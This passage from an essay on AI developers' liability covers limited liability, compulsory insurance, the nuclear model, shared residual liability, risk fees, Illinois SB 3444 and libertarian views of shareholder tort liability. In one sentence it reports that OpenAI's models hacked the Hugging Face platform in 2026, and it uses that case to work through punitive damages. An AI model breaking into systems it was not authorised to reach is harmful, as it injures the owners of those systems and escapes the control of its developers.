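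Controller liability would make much less money available to pay for harm. At Anthropic it would fall on the founders, who will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern it. The seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150bn at the sale price. They would lose that stake in a disaster under any liability rule. Controller liability would put at risk only what they own apart from Anthropic, so it would deter them more as they sold shares and moved the money elsewhere.

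thezvi expects the Trust to be in charge once enough founders leave. A controller rule might then make trustees liable for a company in which they have no stake, which would give them good reason to resign. At OpenAI, the foundation is the obvious controller because it appoints the company's directors, but it would have little left to pay with after a disaster. Victims might argue that Altman was actually in control, but no individual could pay even a small part of $1.2tn.

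Among the people who control AI developers, Musk comes closest to having enough money to make a difference to compensation. His company SpaceX operates the chatbot Grok, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026), and Gulf News puts SpaceX's recent value at about $1.95tn. Under limited liability, victims of a Grok disaster could not claim his shares in the carmaker Tesla, but under a controller rule they could. Trout put Musk's whole fortune at $374bn in 2025. That would pay for fewer than 30,000 deaths, and he would lose part of it as SpaceX lost its value.

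Founders also control Alphabet and Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, although other investors own most of the shares. Both companies make large profits from advertising, which might continue after an AI disaster, so they could pay more than a company that sells only AI. This helps the victims only if the company that owes the damages also owns the advertising business. If the AI work is in a separate subsidiary with few assets, the parent is in the same position as the parents of the companies that ran polluting plants after *Bestfoods*.

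### When no one is left

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Extinction differs from even the worst pandemic because no one would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay damages. A developer could therefore expect to pay no damages for causing it, whatever the liability rule. A sole trader who had pledged her entire fortune would pay no more than a shareholder with limited liability. Trout makes the same point about governments, which cannot act as insurers of last resort for such a catastrophe.

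If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the people who run AI developers would die too, which gives them a non-financial reason to be careful. But a person who thinks only of himself ignores the deaths of about eight billion others. Like the $10bn company, he has too little incentive to be careful because most of the loss falls on other people, and abolishing limited liability would not change that.

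Liability for smaller disasters might still help indirectly. Trout expects that where catastrophic and existential risks are correlated, reducing one will reduce the other. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) hopes courts could use smaller accidents to make developers pay for larger risks, but concedes this won't work for a disaster that comes without warning.

### How far the critic's third step holds

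For an accident that kills 1,500 people, the critic's claim is no longer true of the richest developers, though it is probably true of some small ones. For the imaginary developer, it becomes true at around 8,000 deaths. Anthropic's $232bn would cover about 18,000 deaths if no other creditor had a claim on it, but an epidemic could easily kill more people. Trout finds little consensus among experts on how likely AI is to cause a major catastrophe, and comparing assets with damages doesn't show how likely one is.

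Limited liability could account for most of the unpaid loss in disasters that kill up to a few million people, if shareholders have enough wealth outside the company. In larger disasters, most of the loss would go unpaid even if shareholders gave up everything they owned. Weil, who wants liability to be at the centre of AI governance, also accepts that it works badly for some harms of any size, such as the effect of AI-generated misinformation on an election, because no victim could trace her loss to one developer.

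A critic worried about pandemics can therefore blame limited liability for only part of the problem. The critic's other complaint, that developers risk harm that nobody could pay for, would apply equally to a billionaire who trained the same model in her own name.

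## Insurance, shared liability and liability shields for AI developers

Most proposals for making AI developers pay do not change limited liability. They get the money from insurers, rival developers or the government, or charge the developer before any disaster happens. Other proposals instead reduce what a developer owes its victims.

### Compulsory insurance

A company worth $10bn would not choose to insure against causing a $100bn disaster, because most of the premium would cover other people's losses. A law could require it to buy that insurance. If the insurer could check the company's precautions, the company could then lower its premium each year by taking them.

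With $20bn of cover, the $300m precautions would cut a fair premium by $100m a year and the company's own expected loss by $50m, so the company still would not take them. It would need at least $50bn of cover before the precautions were worth taking. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks.

Hansmann and Kraakman doubted in 1991 that lawmakers could set the right amount of compulsory insurance, because possible damages vary between industries and firms and change with technology faster than regulators can easily follow. They thought the law would at best set a minimum to suit the smallest and safest firms, and at worst a figure with little relation to real losses, like the $10,000 of cover on the taxi in Walkovszky v. Carlton. They also argued that shareholders with many investments can often bear the risk of a huge loss more cheaply than a company can insure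 it.

They still thought insurance could be useful alongside unlimited liability, and gave hazardous waste disposal as an example. In the 1970s many small firms with very little capital did this work. A 1976 statute required them to have minimum assets or insurance and to use more expensive equipment. Superfund then made owners and operators liable for clean-ups, and courts sometimes extended that liability to parent companies, lenders and customers. Afterwards the industry had fewer, larger firms with substantial capital. These legal changes came so close together that it is hard to tell how much of the shift the insurance requirement caused.

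### The nuclear model

American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares the industry with frontier AI, explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits damages for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. At the levels in force since 2024, private insurers cover the first $500m at each site. If damages exceed that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158m per reactor, or roughly $15bn in total. Victims depend on Congress for any further compensation. After a $100bn accident, the two layers would leave more than $80bn unpaid.

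European countries supplement private insurance for nuclear accidents with public money. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700m, the country concerned at least €500m and the member states together at least €300m, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The paper cautions that in a similar scheme for AI, insurers and victims might disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

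Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying a version of the American model to frontier AI developers. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to carry insurance. Making only the developer liable reduces litigation and stops a single disaster from triggering many insurance policies.

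Trout also wants compulsory insurance because the developers that get ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Even a founder who is too overconfident to worry about a possible lawsuit would have to pay this year's premium.

Trout would cap the liability to keep premiums affordable. He suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200bn would make developers do less work without making them more careful. To protect victims, he would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves. In 2024, $200bn was far more than OpenAI or Anthropic could have paid. But Anthropic's cash and short-term investments now exceed that sum, so a $200bn cap could protect it from damages it could pay. Lawmakers who wanted to keep the cap well above what developers could pay would need to set it much higher, and insurers would struggle to provide that much cover.

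### Insurers as inspectors

A good insurer can also prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that insures US reactors against liability for harm to outsiders, sends engineers to inspect the plants and makes recommendations to their operators. Many nuclear utilities also belong to a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

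Some other insurers have done much worse, setting premiums too low to win customers or encouraging them to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. In his later study of frontier AI, Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision lowers risk more than coverage raises it by making customers careless. He thinks this is most likely with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where market pressure is weak.

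For AI, Trout recommends one specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes only. With no competitors to undercut it, the insurer could be strict and pay for safety research. Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the study.

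He doubts that such an insurer would appear without a legal requirement. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If a developer's policy excludes these claims, victims can collect only from the developer's own assets.

### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making rival developers cover whatever the developer responsible for a catastrophe could not pay. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the others pay if one fails.

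Developers that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would also have a reason to watch the rival. Suppose ten companies with $10bn each run the same dangerous process, which is worth running even with precautions. If all ten had to help pay for a $100bn disaster caused by any one of them, one company's precautions would save it $50m a year, as before, but would also save the other nine $50m each. If all ten agreed to take the precautions, each would spend $300m a year and save $500m.

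Each company would do even better if it skipped the precautions while the others took them, so the companies would have to inspect one another. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and share safety tools, and suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust law. But the incentive to cooperate depends on how much the group can pay. If there were only five companies, they could pay only half the damages. The agreement would then save each company $250m, which is less than the precautions cost.

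A developer might take more risks if it knew that rivals would pay for some of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the developer had used up all its own money. He also considers making them pay earlier if the developer's bankruptcy might stop important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology. Those earlier payments could be loans to the developer.

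The greater weakness is that a disaster could hurt all the developers at once. When an insurer fails, the other insurers can usually afford to pay its claims. If an AI catastrophe led governments to shut down frontier models, the other developers would lose much of their value just when they had to pay for the damage.

The table below again uses the imaginary developer worth $1.4tn, which has $100bn left for victims after a disaster. It assumes that four rivals can each contribute $100bn, that insurers pay in full, and that the developer is liable for $13m per death.

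| What victims collect | After 1,500 deaths | After 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assets only | $20bn | $100bn |
| With $20bn of insurance added | $20bn | $120bn |
| With liability capped and fully insured at $200bn | $20bn | $200bn |
| With four rivals sharing the residual loss | $20bn | $500bn |
| **Damages owed without a cap** | **$20bn** | **$1.3tn** |

Insurance and the pool both increase how much the firm can pay by adding other companies' money to its own. After 100,000 deaths, even the pool would leave $800bn unpaid. Pro rata shareholder liability could cover nearly all of that if the shareholders' other investments kept their value.

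### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When an accident causes limited harm but could easily have been a disaster too large to insure, he wants courts to add punitive damages, which a defendant owes on top of compensation, for the larger risk. His rule doesn't raise any of the three ceilings, so the victims of a disaster would collect no more than before, but developers would have a stronger reason to prevent one.

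In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose Hugging Face sued and proved losses of $50m, and the court thought one such intrusion in 1,000 would become a disaster with $900bn of unpaid damages. Weil's rule would then add $900m to the award, which OpenAI could easily afford. If OpenAI expected to pay this much after every such intrusion, its payments for the many smaller accidents would cover the cost of the rare disaster.

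The probability is hard to prove. If the court put it at one in 10,000, the extra charge would be $90m, and at one in 100 it would be $9bn. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely and thinks developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. A supporter of the rule could answer that ordinary damages set the figure at zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low. That is a reasonable defence of rough estimates, but a developer still would not know how much a particular precaution would save.

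Trout also warns that these awards would be unprecedented and might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the $900m award would be 18 times. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) partly supports Weil's side. The court upheld a $10m punitive award after actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

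But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court explained that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. Most victims of an AI disaster would not be parties to Hugging Face's lawsuit, so Weil's rule would probably require the Court to change its approach to punitive damages.

### A fee for every training run

Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee based on the risk before they train a large model, and the government would compensate the victims of any disaster. In the worked example, the fee would be $1bn a year without the precautions and $500m with them, so the company would take the precautions however few assets it had. If the process earned only $400m a year, the company would give it up.

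This is the only scheme here that could charge a developer for the risk of extinction, because it doesn't depend on collecting money afterwards. For smaller disasters, it would give victims access to as much money as the government could raise, which is the most society could pay, but taxpayers would have to cover whatever the fees didn't.

Its success would depend on setting the right fee. When the government indemnified nuclear operators, it based their fees on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely. For AI, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, every year or so about the chance of various disasters. He would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

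A developer would want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and that most respondents be independent. The scoring method rewards honesty only if respondents expect most others to be honest too. It also can't correct a mistake that most experts share, which is a serious limitation when no one has seen the kind of disaster they are estimating.

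Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add the most money to projects with many contributors. One developer's safety research often helps the rest, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay for it.

### Would a developer be liable at all?

Insurers pay only when their customer is liable, and Friedman says that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. American law is unsettled on when developers are liable. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed someone, the victim's family would usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness was a legal cause of the death. Courts often excuse a careless defendant if someone else's deliberate crime did the immediate harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime.

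If a model caused harm without anyone directing it to, there might be no criminal to blame, but the victim's family would still have to prove that the people who built or tested it made a careless decision. Courts could remove the need to prove carelessness by applying strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting, but there is no settled rule that they should.

Florida prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The state's attorney general says the chatbot answered questions about where to find the most students and what type of gun to use. A victim who sued for damages would also have to show how much those answers contributed to the killings.

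The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could then sue a developer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, much as they can sue a carmaker.

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis) is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, causes substantial injury or illness to 500, does more than $1bn of property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Deaths could be added up over twelve months, so a hundred separate accidents might be enough. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

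If several frontier developers had contributed to the AI model, each could owe the whole amount, which helps victims if one of the developers is rich. The model bill would also let victims sue anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it trains or releases models. That could include a parent company or a founder who runs the business, but not passive investors. This is close to LoPucki's controller liability. But the model bill doesn't require insurance, so victims could still go unpaid if a developer and its controllers had too little money.

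### Shields against liability

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) used a similar threshold for the opposite purpose, to protect developers from liability. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February. The protection would have covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1bn of property damage, if the harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

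To qualify, a developer generally had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

Unlike limited liability, SB 3444 would have cancelled the company's own debt. Its effect would have been greatest where the company could pay. After 1,500 deaths from a biological weapon, the families suing the imaginary developer would have lost the whole $20bn. The threshold of 100 deaths would also have created a strange incentive, because a careless developer whose model helped someone kill 99 people could owe damages for all of them, but would owe nothing if one more person died.

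In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use AI, and hoped that state laws would lead to a national framework. Anthropic wanted developers to be transparent and accountable, and called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove.

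There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability in return for safety measures, and the nuclear industry has had such a limit since 1957. But the Price-Anderson Act, which set that limit, also created a fund for victims, while SB 3444 called for documents from developers. Publishing a plan might prevent some disasters, but it would not provide compensation for the victims of others.

In May, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield, according to Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another bill, SB 315, which required outside audits.

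SB 3444 missed its deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

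The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, contains a much narrower shield. It would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them for clients. Developers would have to publish information about how the product works and where it fails, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Supporters argue that a professional with this information can judge when to rely on the product. An injured patient did not choose the product, but she could still sue her doctor for malpractice, and most doctors have insurance. SB 3444 would have left victims of a biological attack without a comparable source of compensation, because terrorists are unlikely to have insurance.

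## Whether limited liability in tort is a privilege or a subsidy

In the fourth step of the argument, the critic claims that limited liability benefits a company's owners at other people's expense. Critics call this a privilege or a subsidy, often as if the two words meant the same thing. A privilege is an exemption from a duty, where other people lack that exemption or could not get it by agreement. A rule subsidizes one party if it moves costs from that party to others, compared with some alternative rule. A claim about a subsidy therefore has no definite meaning until someone states that alternative, which is called the baseline.

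Nearly anyone can get limited liability by forming a company for a modest fee. It therefore differs from a diplomat's exemption from parking fines, which is a privilege because other drivers must pay them. It is closer to free parking for everyone, which is a subsidy if the baseline is that drivers pay for the street. Whether limited liability is still a privilege depends on whether owners could have got it by agreement.

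### What owners could get by contract

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued that companies owe their special features to the state and should accept special controls in exchange. The historian Robert Hessen answered him in a 1979 book, part of which appears in Hessen (2011), *Are Corporations Creatures of the State?* Hessen would call a feature of companies a privilege only if partnerships lack it and no contract could supply it.

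Limited liability for ordinary debts fails this test. A company could write into every loan that the lender can claim only the company's assets, and the statute merely makes that clause unnecessary. Lenders can refuse, or ask an owner for a personal guarantee. In a shorter essay, Hessen asks who would be wronged if businesses adopted such features by contract. Roger Pilon, a libertarian legal theorist, made much the same case in 1979.

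Neither of them extends this argument to torts. Hessen says that limited liability for torts is "obviously" not contractual, because the victims never consent. Klein (2006), in *Is the Corporation a Creature of the State?*, makes the same distinction, although he too defends the corporation against the charge that the state invented it. Carlton could have got his protection against Walkovszky by contract only if he had made an agreement with everyone who might cross a street in New York. A frontier AI developer worried about liability for a pandemic would need one with all of humanity. Some people might sign for a fee, but under limited liability the owners get the protection without paying it.

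The political theorist David Ciepley gives the state a larger role. He argues in *Beyond Public and Private* that companies are not simply private, because government grants them their legal personality and internal governing authority. He told In Motion Magazine that his early reading included Hansmann and Kraakman's argument that property and contract law alone could not create a corporation, because something has to separate the corporation's property and liabilities from those of the people involved.

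That argument helps Ciepley less with limited liability than it seems to. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (Ricks 2017) explains that Hansmann and Kraakman were discussing entity shielding, the reverse of limited liability, when they argued that people could not realistically arrange it by contract. Ciepley doesn't need their argument for torts, because the pedestrian never agreed to limited liability, and that is enough to show that the law supplies it. But the law also supplies the rules that make one person pay for another's careless driving. Someone who thinks those rules should never reach shareholders can agree that limited liability comes from the state and still deny that it takes anything from the victim.

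### A debt the shareholder never owed

Hessen defends limited liability for torts by arguing that passive shareholders owe the victims nothing. Centuries ago, English courts made masters pay for harm their servants did at work. The master had hired, directed and supervised the servant, and usually had more money. Hessen thinks courts were right to extend the rule to sole owners and to partners who run a business, but he argues that it shouldn't cover passive shareholders because they hire and supervise nobody. If he is right, limited liability does not relieve these shareholders of any obligation.

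Pacific Legal Foundation's *More on corporate personhood* likens demanding something from companies in return for limited liability to running a protection racket. In its example, a stranger tells you that a distant cousin you have never met has killed someone in a car accident, so you must compensate the family. He then offers to let you off for $10,000. The analogy would be closer if you had bought a share of your cousin's taxi business and were collecting part of the fares, because shareholders choose to invest and can share in the profits.

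In *Corporations and Limited Liability for Torts*, the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella puts the burden of proof on the critics, asking them to show why a shareholder should pay for an employee's tort when lenders, suppliers and other employees do not. He doubts that even employers should always pay, or that someone who lends a friend a car is responsible if the friend runs a person over. New York law, by contrast, made a cab's owner liable for its driver's torts, which is the only reason Walkovszky had a claim against Seon.

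Pilon took the argument furthest. He reasoned that only human beings commit torts, so the people who commit them should pay without limit and the other shareholders should pay nothing, unless they have agreed to cover their employees' liability. He called the existing rule "an unwarranted disability upon shareholders" because it lets victims take the money shareholders have invested. By this reasoning, Walkovszky should not have been able to collect even the value of Seon's two cabs unless the company had agreed to cover its driver's liability.

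If a shareholder's passivity excuses her from paying the last dollar of damages, it should also excuse her from paying the first, as Hansmann and Kraakman argued using the example of a company with $2bn in assets. Few defenders of limited liability want that result, but it is hard for them to avoid. They could reply that the company is a separate person and the true employer, so its assets are at stake and the shareholder's are not. Hessen and Pilon can't make this reply, because both deny that a company is anything more than the people in it.

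Pilon's defence also depends on a condition that AI developers would struggle to meet. He thought that nobody may put others at risk without being able to pay for the harm, and that the state could require proof of that ability. In his account, shareholders' immunity wrongs no one as long as those requirements are adequate and the people running the business meet them. The engineers and managers of a frontier developer could not meet them for a disaster too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

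Schley bases his defence of passive shareholders on tort law. Strict liability applies to dangerous activities, and he thinks the relevant activity is deciding how much money the company keeps for its debts, not owning its shares. He adds that when a driver with no money hits someone, courts do not look for a richer person with some connection to the accident. But critics compare shareholders to employers, not to people who blast rock, and an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness even if she was careful herself.

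### Profits, votes and partners

One argument for treating shareholders like employers is that people who take the profits of a business should bear its losses. Pilon objected that lenders, customers and taxpayers profit from companies too. Kinsella points out that someone who buys Exxon shares on the stock market pays the previous holder, whereas customers pay Exxon. But lenders get fixed interest and customers get the fuel they paid for. Shareholders get whatever is left, so they are the ones who gain when a company saves $300m by skipping its precautions. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it only justifies making each shareholder bear losses in proportion to her share of the profit.

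Shareholders also elect the directors, who appoint the officers, who hire everyone else. Kinsella replies that a single shareholder has hardly any influence and that lenders or unions often have more. He is right about the single shareholder, but shareholders together can usually replace the board. At Alphabet and Meta, outside investors can't, even together, because the founders hold most of the votes. The argument for shareholder liability based on voting power therefore applies to Mark Zuckerberg but hardly applies to a pension fund that owns Meta shares.

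Partnership law gives critics their best precedent. Each partner is liable for all the damages from torts that employees commit in the course of business, even employees she has never met. Hessen attributes this to the partners' role in management, and notes that limited partners, who only put in money, have limited liability as shareholders do. Yet a partner in a very large firm may have as little say over a distant office as a shareholder has, and the traditional rule still made her pay. Pilon accepted that, by the same reasoning, partners should not be liable for one another either. Hessen would have made each partner pay a proportionate share of the damages for accidents, which is close to Hansmann and Kraakman's rule.

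Other libertarians side with the critics. The economist Murray Rothbard accepted the contract defence for ordinary debts, but in 1970 he called limited liability for torts an illegitimate special privilege, if a minor one. He later rejected all liability for other people's torts, which may explain why Kinsella (2011), in *Corporate Personhood, Limited Liability, and Double Taxation*, counts him as an ally. When another website republished Kinsella's essay in 2012, its editor argued in a note that some liability for other people's torts is just. The editor also rejected a comparison he saw in the essay between shareholders and the citizens of a democracy, who can't opt out of what their government does.

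Piet-Hein van Eeghen objects to the company's status as a separate entity, from which limited liability follows. As Klein describes his view, that status is a product of state intervention and would not exist in a truly free market. *Corporate Personhood* (2006) recounts van Eeghen's dispute with Hessen, who denied that the law makes a company the owner of the firm's assets separately from its shareholders. Klein replies that limited liability for contracts was standard in joint-stock companies long before statutes made it the default. This does not meet van Eeghen's objection for torts, where Klein agrees that no contract could limit liability.

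### Compared with what?

Each side in this dispute compares limited liability with a different baseline. In the earlier example, a $10bn company does $100bn of harm. Its founder controls it, owns 20 per cent and has $20bn elsewhere. Mutual funds own the other 80 per cent. For a founder who did nothing wrong herself, the table shows how much of the unpaid $90bn limited liability spares her and the funds each, compared with four other rules.

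| Baseline | Founder | Mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who did wrong themselves pay | 0 | 0 |
| Whoever controls the company pays | $20bn | 0 |
| Every shareholder pays in proportion | $18bn | $72bn |
| Every shareholder is liable as a partner | up to $20bn | up to $90bn |

Pilon and Kinsella would choose the top row and see no subsidy. Hessen's principle that whoever controls a business should answer for its torts leads to the second row. A critic who says the law subsidizes all the owners of AI companies has to accept one of the lower two rows.

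Partnership is arguably the natural baseline, because people who run a business together for profit and file no papers are partners by default. A defender of limited liability can answer that this default is a legal rule like any other, and that judges made it for people who ran their businesses themselves. No baseline is neutral, but Kinsella can't avoid that problem by putting the burden of proof on critics, because doing so chooses the baseline in the top row and asks everyone else to argue against it.

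### Personal bankruptcy

Sole traders can also leave victims unpaid. Suppose one owes $1m for an accident and owns $200,000. If we ignore any property bankruptcy law lets her keep, her victims get $200,000. The court can usually cancel the other $800,000 unless she injured them deliberately, so she keeps what she earns afterwards. If she had run the business through a company holding $50,000 of her money, and had not caused the accident herself, the victims would have got $50,000 and she would have kept $150,000.

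No change to company law would have produced the $800,000, yet anyone who thinks that every unpaid victim proves a subsidy has to call that sum a subsidy too. The critic can reasonably complain only about the $150,000, because the owner still has it. Limited liability helps an owner only if she has something left to protect, unlike bankruptcy, which helps people who have already given up nearly everything.

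### Who gets the money

The fourth step also assumes that the benefit goes to the owners. In the worked example, limited liability is worth $300m a year to the owners, because they would shut down the dangerous process if they were liable for all the harm. It costs strangers $900m a year in expected harm.

Today's shareholders may not have received much of that $300m. It is worth about $3bn to an investor who wants a 10 per cent return. If the founder sells her shares at a price that reflects this value, she keeps her part of the $3bn and the buyers earn an ordinary return. If rival companies run the same process, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the gain. Workers can get some of it through higher pay, particularly where the company pays them in shares, as Anthropic does.

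A saver whose pension fund bought shares late may thus have gained almost nothing from limited liability on average, and would lose money if Congress abolished it. But it still protects the money she holds elsewhere, which might otherwise go to the victims after a disaster.

### A subsidy on purpose

Some defenders of limited liability accept that it is a subsidy. Millon finds the usual efficiency arguments for it unpersuasive and thinks it is best understood as a subsidy that creditors pay for to encourage business investment. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who published a book on the rule in 2016, defend it because capping investors' losses lets businesses take more risks at a lower cost. If the public gains enough from new medicines, railways or AI models, a legislature could decide that the subsidy is worth its cost.

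Defending limited liability in tort as a subsidy is a respectable position, since governments subsidize many things. But most subsidies come out of a budget, where legislators can see the amount and taxpayers share the cost. The cost of this subsidy falls on whoever is injured, and the subsidy is largest for the businesses that could do the most harm relative to their assets. No legislature checks whether such a business does enough good to justify it.

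Under Verstein's plan to make the incorporating state pay, victims would recover damages and investors would keep their limited liability. Shareholders would still receive a subsidy, but taxpayers would pay for it, and states might choose more carefully which companies to charter.

Millon would keep the subsidy but withhold it from owners who abuse it. Controlling shareholders whose business is likely to injure people would lose their protection if they had not provided a reasonable amount of insurance or cash. Those who had would keep it, even if an accident was worse than anyone could sensibly have planned for. This works well for taxis, but for a frontier developer a court would have to decide whether $20bn of cover is reasonable when the possible harm runs to trillions and insurers won't sell more.

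### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes extending the corporate form to businesses that AI agents run. Each "A-corp" could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Identifiable people would have to own it, but AI systems would manage it, using a digital certificate to show which actions were the company's. The arrangement is meant to let a court tell which of millions of interchangeable agents caused a harm. It is also meant to make the agents careful, because they need money and computing power for almost any goal and could lose them if the A-corp had to pay damages.

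Arbel and colleagues say that the human owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If the owners' liability ends there, the victims in every other case bear whatever loss the A-corp can't cover. Suppose someone sets up an A-corp with $5,000 of computing time, and its agents defraud people of $1m. If the owner wasn't careless, the victims would be about $995,000 short. Shavell's problem also arises, because agents with only $5,000 to lose have little reason to avoid a fraud that brings in more.

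The proposal also exposes a gap in Hessen's principle that whoever controls a business should answer for its torts. Software controls this business, so the principle would make the software liable, but the software has no money except the company's. The human owner, who started the business and takes its profits, would count as passive. A defender of limited liability would have to say that setting up a company and deciding how little to put into it, as Carlton did, is itself a kind of control.

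### Passive shareholders and controllers

For passive shareholders, the fourth step is true only if we accept a baseline that its opponents have principled reasons to reject. Limited liability protects these shareholders from a claim that partnership law would allow and that the victims never agreed to give up. But the shareholders didn't choose the risk, and the price of their shares may already have included most of the gain. The critic can fairly say that the business as a whole shifts costs to strangers, but it is harder to say that the law has done each shareholder a favour and that she owes something in return.

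The case for holding controllers liable is much stronger, and much of it comes from defenders of the corporation. Hessen called it an injustice that a controlling owner can make decisions in the name of a company with too little money and insurance. Pilon thought shareholders who themselves act wrongly should have unlimited liability, and gave the one-man company as the clearest case. Even Kinsella allows that a manager who causes the harm may have to pay.

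Hessen considered the question irrelevant to giant companies, because they had enough insurance or assets to pay any claim. That was reasonable in 1979, but the hypothetical AI developer with $100bn left for victims would run out of money after compensating for about 7,700 deaths. Limited liability could still protect the founder's fortune outside the company, even if she had decided to release the model, unless the victims could prove she had been careless.

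## The right to impose risks one cannot pay for

Another objection to dangerous businesses starts from Pilon's condition that nobody may put others at risk without being able to pay for the harm. If he was right, a company that cannot pay is open to the same objection as a person who cannot, whether or not limited liability is a privilege.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), defends a very small state, so libertarians can't easily dismiss its discussion of this idea as a regulator's argument. Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary. In his fourth chapter, he asks whether someone who crosses it without permission has done something forbidden or merely owes compensation (p. 57). Full compensation, in his sense, leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been if the boundary had not been crossed.

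### Why paying afterwards may not be enough

Nozick objects to letting people do anything to one another as long as they pay full compensation afterwards, partly because he considers the resulting division of gains unfair and arbitrary (pp. 63–65). If a farmer would accept $100 for the use of her field and a film company would pay up to $500, they would normally settle on a price in between. If the company could use the field first and compensate her later, it would pay only $100 and keep the whole gain.

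Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate. A rule that allows an act only if the victim receives full compensation would in effect forbid acts that cause such injuries (pp. 65–66). Nozick calls this a difficult issue and does not pursue it.

He discusses fear at greater length. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month, and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month jumping at noises (p. 66). The attacker can compensate the people he injures, but nobody compensates the others for their fear. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in preventing such attacks as well as in compensating the victims (p. 67).

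Nozick would consider banning an act only if it crossed someone's boundary (p. 67), so fear alone can't justify a ban. His argument for a ban also fails if the duty to pay compensation deters enough attacks that people aren't afraid (p. 69). That is least likely when the attacker has no money, because the duty then gives him little reason to hold back, as in Shavell's model.

### Why not forbid every risk

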